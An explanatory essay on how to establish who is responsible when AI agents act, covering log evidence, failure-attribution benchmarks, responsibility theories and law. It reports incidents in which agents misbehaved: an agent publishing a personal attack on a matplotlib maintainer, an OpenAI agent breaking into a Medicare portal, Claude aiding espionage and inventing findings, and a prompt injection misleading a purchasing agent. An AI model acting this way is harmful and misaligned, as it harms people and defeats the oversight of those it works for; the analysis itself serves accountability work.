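Even with the right text, the signature proves only that somebody who could unlock Dana's phone approved the request at a certain time. It doesn't show that Dana read it, and people who approve many requests often stop reading them closely.

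The payment service could require Dana to type the amount or pick the intended item from several similar ones, rather than just tap to approve. The laboratory could also insert an occasional request that she ought to refuse, as Anthropic did with its testers. These checks take time, and they are better evidence that she paid attention than that she understood what she approved. A careful accountant would notice a price of €5,800 where €580 was expected, but might not know that a reagent was the wrong grade for the experiment. An approval record is therefore more informative if it includes what the person saw and which part of the decision they were qualified to judge.

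### From the record to the event

A record can be authentic and still be wrong. C's recording software might log every order but omit the pages C read, or misclassify a request for a price quote as a purchase. If C's model writes the summaries, they may describe the actions C planned instead of the ones it took.

Dalugoda acknowledges that a planted instruction could lead a legitimate agent to add a correctly signed entry with a misleading summary of its action, and that HDP can't detect this by itself. HDP can expose an action that has no delegation entry, but only if someone knows about the action from another source.

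The other obvious source of records is the receiving service, in this case the supplier. Its record of the order, with the product code, price and delivery address, is good evidence of what arrived, but the supplier could not see what happened inside the laboratory. It may also be reluctant to preserve a copy of the planted text, which was on its own page. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of collusion among all the operators.

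Comparing two records helps most when they come from separate sources. Suppose the laboratory's log and the supplier's log each misstate the item in one order out of 100. If the errors are independent, both logs will be wrong about the same order only once in 10,000 orders. If the supplier's software copies its description from C's message, both logs will contain C's mistakes, and their agreement adds no evidence that the description is correct. An investigator therefore has to find out where the content of each record came from.

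An accident in AI research shows that a second record can reveal which step of a run was altered. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 benchmark, contains 12,326 failed agent runs with known causes, made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting an error. Some of the runs used Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others and keeps a ledger of its instructions. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) found that in 636 of 811 such runs, the injected step was the only one that differed from its ledger entry.

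The researchers removed the ledger before testing their own method because it would have revealed the answer. An auditor would want to keep it. Comparing two lists could identify the altered step in 78% of the runs, without any understanding of the task. But nobody had tried to hide the change in these runs, and someone falsifying a log would probably alter the ledger too.

### From the event to its cause

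Even a complete and accurate log may not show which step caused a failure. Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether AI models can identify that step. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and average 9 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted system, and range from 5 to 130 steps.

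Experts labelled each log with the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it made the "decisive" mistake, and settled disagreements over several rounds. A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adapt. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

Averaged over the original tests, the best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Those figures are now out of date. Guo and colleagues reached 54% step accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest step accuracy on the hand-crafted logs, 39%, achieved simply by prompting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *Error-Propagation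 Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which traces how errors spread and then asks a model whether correcting a suspect step would have made the task succeed.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, algorithm-generated | Step, algorithm-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best step result in the original tests, 2025 | – | 9% | – | 26% |
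| Always naming the last or first step, whichever is better | – | 12% | – | 16% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 67% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 79% | 39% | 62% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 82% | 36% | 67% | 51% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 hand-crafted logs and 63 algorithm-generated ones, so one hand-crafted log shifts the hand-crafted score by 3.6 percentage points. Newer models may also do better, but as of October 2026 the best published methods named the wrong step in nearly half of the shorter logs and most of the longer ones.

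Zheng and colleagues argue that bigger models are not consistently better at this task. That is true among the seven small models they tested, but the five commercial models did much better, finding the right step in 43% to 52% of the algorithm-generated logs, compared with 8% to 22% for the small models. More surprisingly, small models seem to contain information that they don't use in their answers. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of one small model, Qwen 7B, found the step in 48% of these logs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. The classifier learned from labelled failures, so it may have picked up where in a log the labelled step usually falls. That alone is unlikely to explain the result, because always naming the first step is right only 16% of the time.

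### Why the right step is hard to find

Later steps often look worse than the original mistake. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. A judge that looks for the most obvious problem tends to blame one of the recovery attempts. The paper's method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they relied on, and it correctly identified the original mistake in 34% of the hand-crafted logs in the test set.

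Records that trace the flow of information can also miss errors. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error went into the final answer. A provenance record would correctly link the answer to the program's output but wouldn't show that the agent had misread it. When Guo and colleagues gave their judge only such links, its step accuracy on the Who&When logs rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. It rose by another 2 to 3 when they added a check of how each agent had used its source. The method did much better on *Who&When Pro*'s Magentic-One runs, at 81%, perhaps because an error inserted into a working run is easier to spot than one that arose naturally.

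Sometimes there may be no single right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several steps can reasonably count as the cause. In the €80 overspend in Dana's laboratory, C's order and D's order were each within their limits, and the total would have been acceptable if either had not been placed. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive mistake was probably A's, because A had earlier given out two limits that added up to €1,200. Someone who thought C should have checked the remaining budget would read the same log and name a different step.

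In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested how often a failed run contains a decisive step. They used simulated customer service tasks for an airline and a shop, where a computer can reset the database and replay a run. For each of 596 failures, they looked for the first database change that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66 (11%). In most of the others, the agent stopped when it could still have finished the task.

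In those cases, the "decisive" label conventionally marks the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. A rule that named the last step without reading anything was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three of the test sets. A high score on such a benchmark may show only that a method has learned the convention. The 11% comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the share varied from none to 87% across other agents and tasks, so it is a reason to check each benchmark's labels rather than an estimate for agents in general.

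A judge that can run experiments may do better than one that only reads. *Verifying the Verifiers* gave AI judges a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could run code and tests, to investigate failures on a software engineering benchmark. The best judge reached a kappa of 0.83, compared with 0.93 between human annotators. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's failures to the task. These judges sorted failures into categories rather than picking one step from a log, so the result doesn't contradict the low step accuracies.

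The laboratory could run a similar experiment on C. Because a model's choices vary from run to run, it could use a saved copy of the supplier's page to rerun C's task 20 times with the planted text and 20 times without it. If C chose the wrong item 17 times with the text and once without it, the text very probably caused the original error. Suppose the laboratory then restored the text but had A specify an exact catalogue number, and C chose correctly all 20 times. A's vague instruction would then also be a cause, since removing either it or the planted text would probably have prevented the wrong order. The experiment requires the saved page and the same version of the model, so it may be impossible by the time anyone disputes the bill.

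## What would such records have shown in real incidents?

Anyone investigating the wrong order at Dana's laboratory could ask the laboratory for its logs. In real incidents, an anonymous stranger or the company under suspicion may hold the logs. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much the public can then learn about the five facts: an agent's published attack on a programmer, a break-in at an Australian government website, and an espionage campaign.

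### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun, in the name of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh refused it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). It later published an apology but left the attack online.

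The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement quoted by Shambaugh, the operator called the project a "social experiment" in which the agent was supposed to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The agent had its own accounts and ran on OpenClaw, the program behind Moltbook's agents. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

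The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. But the denial includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The statements on either side are denials, so the operator probably left out a "not". The messages between operator and agent would show whether the operator told the agent what to say, but the operator hasn't published them in full.

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. These figures are his judgement, and much of his evidence counts only against the last possibility. He obtained a record from GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, that shows 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack 8 hours in. The long posts followed one another too quickly for a person to have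 researched and written them by hand. But the activity and the speed of the posts would look the same if the operator had sent one line telling the agent to retaliate.

To support the 5% figure, Shambaugh cites an early study that attributed 54% of Moltbook's activity to people posing as bots. The study is almost certainly Li's timing study, which is weak evidence that a person wrote anything.

There is less evidence on whether the operator gave the order. The agent commented that its operator had told it to stop arguing only after the incident, but in the same comment it named itself as the one who had deployed it, and Shambaugh gives the comment little weight. He considers the apology and the lack of further attacks inconsistent with trolling. However, the operator stayed anonymous and could have sent instructions at any time. Gizmodo noticed that a post titled "Today's Topic", apparently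 a template, had appeared on the blog before the attack. Either a person or the agent could have filled in such a template. Shambaugh's preference for the explanation that the agent acted without orders is reasonable, though it depends heavily on the word of the operator, who has the most to lose if the explanation is wrong.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

An OpenClaw agent takes its personality from a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's version described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down". The operator says they don't know when that second line was added, and mentions that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks a person wrote the misspelled lines and that others look machine-written.

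Either the operator wrote the line, and so told the agent to be combative, or the agent added it because the operator had let it rewrite its own instructions without checking them. A dated history of the file, with the author of each change, would show which happened, and Shambaugh had asked for one before the operator came forward. The agent already published its work on GitHub, so saving each version of the file there would have taken almost no effort. Outsiders have only two copies, one from the operator and one from the agent. These match except for several lines missing from the end of the agent's copy, but both came from the same setup, so their agreement is little evidence of who wrote what.

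The history alone wouldn't prove that "Don't stand down" led to the attack. An investigator could test this by rerunning the agent with and without the line, as the laboratory could rerun C with and without the planted text. That would require the operator to have also logged which model was behind each action.

Publishing the attack and leaving it online were separate actions. The operator may not have known about the post before it appeared. By their own account, though, the agent later told them about the negative feedback, and they replied only "you should act more professional". They could have taken the post down or stopped the agent, but they kept the agent running for six days after publication. Their own statement is therefore enough to show that they knew while the post was online and could have intervened.

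Even a complete log would not show what the operator hoped for, because someone who was indifferent and someone who wanted drama could both have written "Respond how you want."

Shambaugh argues that whether an agent attacks people on request or unprompted matters less than many people think, because both kinds of agent are dangerous. That is true for the next target, but the answer affects which remedies would work. A model that refused to write personal attacks would help in both cases, whereas locking SOUL.md would help only if the agent had been editing its own character.

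### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government then announced plans in November 2026 for a dedicated AI regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the server's program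 files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

This happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff read it the next afternoon.

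OpenAI has not disputed the main points. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologises that its models accessed Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation in ways "they were not authorised to". Chief strategy officer Jason Kwon called the breach accidental at a parliamentary hearing covered in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

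OpenAI therefore set the goal, and the agent chose how to pursue it. It isn't public whether an employee wrote the task or a program generated it, though a program is quite possible because the company needs tasks for billions of runs. The task's history would show which it was. There is no sign that anyone approved the break-in or knew of it at the time, but somebody at OpenAI must have decided to run agents with reduced safeguards and internet access. A record of who approved that setup, and what risks they considered, would be more useful to an investigator than anything the agent wrote during the run.

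The agent got in without a private account, password or any other credentials. Delegation tokens could not have prevented this, because the agent never had to present one. OpenAI could have restricted which sites the agent could reach, or had a monitor stop the run. If Services Australia had known about the flaw, it could have prevented the breach by fixing it.

### An unread log

OpenAI already had the record it needed in June, but nobody had read it. Up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before the security team documented what had happened. An automatic alert might have shortened that delay, but better logging would not have. Reading everything afterwards is also expensive. OpenAI said around the start of October that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

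OpenAI chose to wait the other 29 days. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected, and that it now thinks partial information is better than none.

Kwon agreed that the Australian breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. If OpenAI's software had automatically signed every request its agents sent, any log the portal kept of those requests would have included the company's name from the first day. Services Australia would still have needed a reason to check the log, but once it did, it could have contacted OpenAI in June.

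The server's own logs would also help establish what the agent took. In its email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese similarly said in September that no personal information "is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The public cannot tell whether the government had checked this against its own logs or was relying on OpenAI. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

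Records are less help in showing whether the agent treated the portal's restrictions as a prohibition or merely as an obstacle. Its written reasoning might mention permission, but a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its choice. The published facts fit an agent that pursued its instructions too far and one that turned against them equally well, though the government's phrase "a rogue AI agent" suggests the second.

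### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each operation. People chose the targets and approved the move from examining a target to attacking it, the use of stolen logins, and the final selection of data to take. Claude chose most of the steps in between.

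The attackers told Claude they worked for security companies and were carrying out defensive tests. An accurate log of Claude's instructions would therefore contain a false account of the attackers' goal. An investigator would need evidence from outside the conversation to correct it, such as confirmation from the targets that they had never agreed to a test.

Outsiders doubted several parts of the account. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, objected that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that defenders normally share so that others can look for the same attacker. China's embassy in Washington denied involvement. Others questioned whether Claude could have done so much unaided. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. Anthropic also first reported that the attack made thousands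 of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands in total, often several per second. A person could not type that fast, but an ordinary script could easily send requests at that rate.

These doubts concern different facts, so different records would address them. Anthropic has Claude's side of the sessions, which could show how many steps the model chose and how many a person chose. An independent auditor could check the 80% to 90% estimate against those sessions without publishing them, if Anthropic explained what it had counted. The percentage could refer to actions, hours or effort, and each would give a different result.

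The same sessions can't prove who employed the people at the keyboard. Account details and working hours may point towards a country, but an attacker can fake both. A government with other intelligence might identify the group, but a record of an agent's delegations and actions wouldn't, because the chain of delegation starts with an account, and the person behind this one had good reason to lie about their identity.

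### The five facts side by side

| Fact | Attack on Shambaugh | Medicare portal | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The operator for the coding work; disputed for the attack | OpenAI; unclear whether a person wrote the task | The attackers, who gave Claude a false purpose |
| Who chose the action | Probably the agent | The agent | People chose the targets, Claude most of the steps |
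| Who approved it, and how | The operator, through a standing instruction to respond without asking; perhaps also directly | Nobody, as far as is known | The attackers, at a few points in each operation |
| Whose credentials the agent used | Its own accounts, set up for the experiment | None | The attackers' Claude accounts and stolen logins |
| Who could have stopped it | The operator, certainly once the post was online | OpenAI, if somebody or something had been monitoring the run | The attackers at each approval, and Anthropic once it noticed |

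In each case, most of the evidence about decisions came from one party with a stake in how the incident looked. Rathbun's operator wanted to avoid blame. OpenAI wanted the breach to look accidental, which it probably was. The campaign embarrassed Anthropic but also advertised its model's capabilities. An outside service holding dated copies would reduce the reliance on the operator's account in the Rathbun case. Checking the two companies' accounts would require an auditor with access to the original sessions.

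The matplotlib case has the simplest missing evidence of the three, a few short messages and the history of one text file, yet it is also the case where it remains least certain who directed the agent. OpenAI had far more data, but its security team eventually read it and a parliament could question its executives, while nobody could compel the anonymous operator in the matplotlib case to produce anything.

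### Would a label have helped?

In the Rathbun case, the label depends on what the operator did, which is in dispute. Shambaugh would call the attack autonomous if the operator played no part in it and semi-autonomous if they ordered or approved it. An investigator can't choose a label until someone has established the operator's role, and the label then adds nothing to that finding.

The label "autonomous" fits the Medicare breach well. With that label, Services Australia would have known it was probably not dealing with a human intruder who planned to sell the data, which is useful in the first hours of a response. But the label also fits the most likely version of the Rathbun case. The Rathbun agent had an operator who told it not to ask before responding, while the Medicare agent was in an internal run at a large company. An investigator who looked only at the label would miss the decisions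 that made each incident possible.

The espionage campaign could get any of the three labels, depending on how human involvement is measured. Under the rule applied earlier to Dana's orders, an agent is a hybrid only if people decide more than 10% of the actions. Suppose an operation had 2,000 steps and people decided five of them. Their share would be 0.25%, so the agent would be autonomous. If people did 15% of the work, as the middle of Anthropic's range implies, the agent was a hybrid. If only the choice of target and the decision to attack matter, the agent was human-controlled. "Hybrid" is the least misleading label, but it would also cover an operation in which Claude picked the targets and people typed the commands.

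Labels worked better for simple decisions that people had to make before they knew all the facts. Shambaugh had reserved the task for human beginners, so to turn down the code he needed to know only that an agent had submitted it, not how closely the operator supervised the agent.

The Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Such a rule needs a trigger that a company can recognise quickly, and "an agent entered a system without authorisation, and no person approved it" would be enough. OpenAI could have reported that much by 12 August, four weeks before it sent the email.

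## Who is answerable once the facts are known?

OpenAI could have reported the Medicare breach in August 2026 before anyone had decided who should pay for it. Similarly, everyone at Dana's laboratory could agree on who did what in C's €580 order, and the supplier would still want its money. The laboratory could argue that the loss should fall on the company that trained C's model, the supplier whose page misled C, or whoever planted the text. Even with more facts, settling the argument would require a rule about which facts matter.

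### Can it be nobody's fault?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that there may be no fair way to hold anybody responsible for what some machines do. People are normally responsible for a machine if they know how it behaves and can control it. If a lathe injures its operator, the manufacturer is responsible if the operator followed the manual, and the operator is responsible otherwise. But a machine that learns can keep changing the rules it follows after it leaves the factory. Neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and there is no point in punishing the machine. Matthias called this a responsibility gap and thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines.

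C fits the description in part, since nobody wrote a rule that led it to that item. But a person can foresee a kind of event without predicting the particular one. A dog owner knows that dogs bite, even without knowing whom theirs will bite. Nobody could have predicted this €580 order, but prompt injection is a familiar attack, and a company that lets an agent buy things from the open web can expect that a page will eventually mislead the agent. The overspend fits the description even less, because anyone could have foreseen it by adding up A's two limits of €600.

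The argument is stronger for kinds of harm that nobody could reasonably have expected, and stronger for blame than for payment. Strict liability can make a careful company pay for damage it didn't foresee, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

### Blaming the nearest person

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite mistake, which is to blame a person who had little control over an accident. She called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

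One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors and paid too little attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

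If Dana had clicked "approve" on C's order, she could easily have been blamed in the same way. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so her click would be weak evidence that she was more careless than other people. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability. D could also become a crumple zone. Its order was the correct one, but it came second and took the total over €1,000, so a hurried reviewer might blame D for the overspend.

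Sometimes, though, the person closest to the incident is at fault. Waymo's remote assistant had one question to answer about the school bus and answered it wrongly. To judge whether blame is fair, an investigator needs to know what the person saw, how long they had to respond, what training they had and whether they could have refused.

### Control without a click

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for meaningful human control in 2018. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for its effects.

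C failed the first condition when it placed the wrong order, because it responded to the planted text instead of Dana's good reasons for wanting a particular reagent. Whether the laboratory met the second condition depends on who set C up. A technician who knew about prompt injection, chose the €600 limit with it in mind and accepted responsibility for the result would probably satisfy it. If Dana merely installed a product advertised as able to handle the shopping, nobody at the laboratory may satisfy it.

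Tracing in this sense requires more than a trace identifier can provide, because the identifier could lead an auditor to Dana's name even if she had no idea what C was able to do. The conditions also don't require a person to approve each action. An agent that reliably acts on its principal's reasons could meet both conditions without asking anybody. Asking for approval doesn't guarantee that an agent meets either condition, since the person it asks may not understand the question.

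The conditions are more helpful to a designer than to a court, because they specify what should have been in place before C started work but not how to divide €580 if it wasn't.

### A person or company always answers

Another view is that an agent's independence never relieves people of responsibility. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of a panel, 72% of whom agreed that governance treating agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. BCG reports that in an earlier survey by the same two organisations, 69% of executives thought companies would have to manage differently to hold "agentic AI accountable" for its decisions and actions. That wording makes the AI itself answerable, an idea most of the later panel rejected. A manager could still agree with both statements if they believed that people remain responsible but need new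 methods to supervise agents.

California has written part of this view into law. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

Suppose C had ordered the wrong grade of a chemical and it injured a technician. The laboratory could not defend itself by saying that C had acted alone, even though C alone had chosen the chemical. It could try to show that a faulty fume cupboard caused the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the supplier was partly to blame for mislabelling the bottle.

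The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill behind the section, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. It gives the example of a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

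Business groups objected that the bill might exclude any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The April 2025 version they were discussing had no exceptions. The final section explicitly protects those three kinds of evidence, which answers most of the objection. Judges now have the harder task of distinguishing the barred argument that "the AI did it by itself" from the permitted argument that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", because a skilled lawyer could present the first as the second.

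The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a supporter that the committee quotes, accepts that the section doesn't make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. The section takes the same excuse away from everyone who developed, modified or used the AI, but it doesn't determine which of them is answerable.

### Two rulings on one shopping agent

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI search company, is largely about that choice. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant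 identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order pending the outcome of the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* says she did so because Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had permitted. Her ruling was supported by *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an older case in which the Ninth Circuit held that a website may shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026)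 notes that Chesney still thought the question was close. Her order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the injunction. Chesney had concentrated on whether anyone had authorised the access, but the three appeal judges first asked whose access it was. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, which the judges read as a person, including a company. The Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon, because it is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). Perplexity was a person, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The requests came from the user's computer,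 so the judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

The judges also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. They were concerned that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an agent. The claim under California law failed too. That law defines access more broadly, but it still applies to the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

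Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a delivery address. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. Rijo (2026) notes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges didn't choose between these descriptions, because the route of the requests was enough to decide the appeal.

The court also limited its ruling: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The ruling covers access under the two hacking statutes, on the evidence available before trial. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other law, such as tort, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its users. Cooley adds that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. A court might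 well reach a different result for a buying agent that runs in its developer's data centre, as many do.

The ruling therefore treats the user as the one who "accessed" Amazon, but it doesn't decide who chose the product or who should pay for a mistake. This is awkward for users, who know least about where the Assistant sends its requests. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them instead of Perplexity.

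On 18 August, Amazon asked for a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin writes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that Amazon also uses the complaint to accuse Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that server evidence contradicted.

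That accusation is unproven, but the appeal was unusually vulnerable to this kind of factual dispute. According to Rijo, the clearest account of how the requests travelled came from a brief by outside groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and the judges found it consistent with how both companies described their systems. If the companies now disagree about that route, a court could use logs of the traffic between the three sets of computers to decide who "accessed" Amazon.

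### Bound by the order

The immediate question between Dana's laboratory and its supplier is whether C's order created a contract. The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which countries can adopt as their own law. If the two sides have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

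Attribution here is a legal rule about whose act the order is, and it doesn't depend on who picked the item. The laboratory used C to buy supplies, so the order would be the laboratory's. Suppliers need a rule like this because they can't investigate how every customer's software works before shipping an order.

The Model Law also bars the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. A supplier that received an order for 5,000 identical bottles from a laboratory that usually buys five would have to be careful. C's order looked normal, so the supplier could probably rely on it unless the supplier had planted the text or been warned about it. The outcome would then depend on what the supplier knew, which nobody could establish from C's log.

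### When software is a defective product

By contrast, the EU's new product liability rules focus on the people who make a product rather than those who use it. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 and expressly count software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

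The wrong order wouldn't qualify. The rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. They also exclude property used exclusively for professional purposes, so the laboratory couldn't claim for ruined equipment. The technician injured by the chemical could claim if a defect in the agent software caused the injury.

In C's case, the manufacturer of a defective agent couldn't reduce what it owed the injured person by pointing to whoever planted the text, because its liability to that person doesn't shrink when a third party also contributed. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. A missing log could therefore hurt the manufacturer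 that failed to keep it, even though a gap in the evidence tends to hurt the claimant under ordinary rules of proof.

### Putting a number on responsibility

Some losses have several causes, and it would be convenient to calculate each party's share. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure in 2004 that looks suited to the job. They ask how far a party's choice was from deciding the outcome. If *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that choice decisive, the party's degree of responsibility is

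1 / (1 + *k*)

Suppose three managers vote on a purchase, two votes are enough, and all three vote yes. No single vote was decisive, because the other two would have carried the purchase anyway. For one manager's vote to be decisive, one of the others would have had to vote no. So *k* is 1, and each manager scores 1/2. If the vote had been two to one in favor, each manager who voted yes would score 1.

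In the overspend, C's order of €580 and D's of €500 each score 1, because the total would have stayed within €1,000 if either order had not been placed. A's decision to hand out two limits of €600 also scores 1, because C's order would have failed if the limits had been €500. The three scores add up to 3 rather than 1, so they can't be shares of the €80.

If a third sub-agent, E, also orders goods for €500, the total is €1,580. C's score is still 1, because without its order the total would be exactly €1,000. D's score falls to 1/2, even though D has done the same thing as before, because another order would now have to be removed before D's made the difference.

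That is one reason not to use the measure to assign blame. Another is that it ignores knowledge and motive. One of the three managers might have read the request carefully and been deceived by a forged quotation, another might have approved it without reading it, and the third might have taken a bribe, yet all three score 1/2. A company could also lower each manager's score by adding approvers, without anyone becoming more careful. If ten managers vote yes and two votes suffice, each scores only 1/9.

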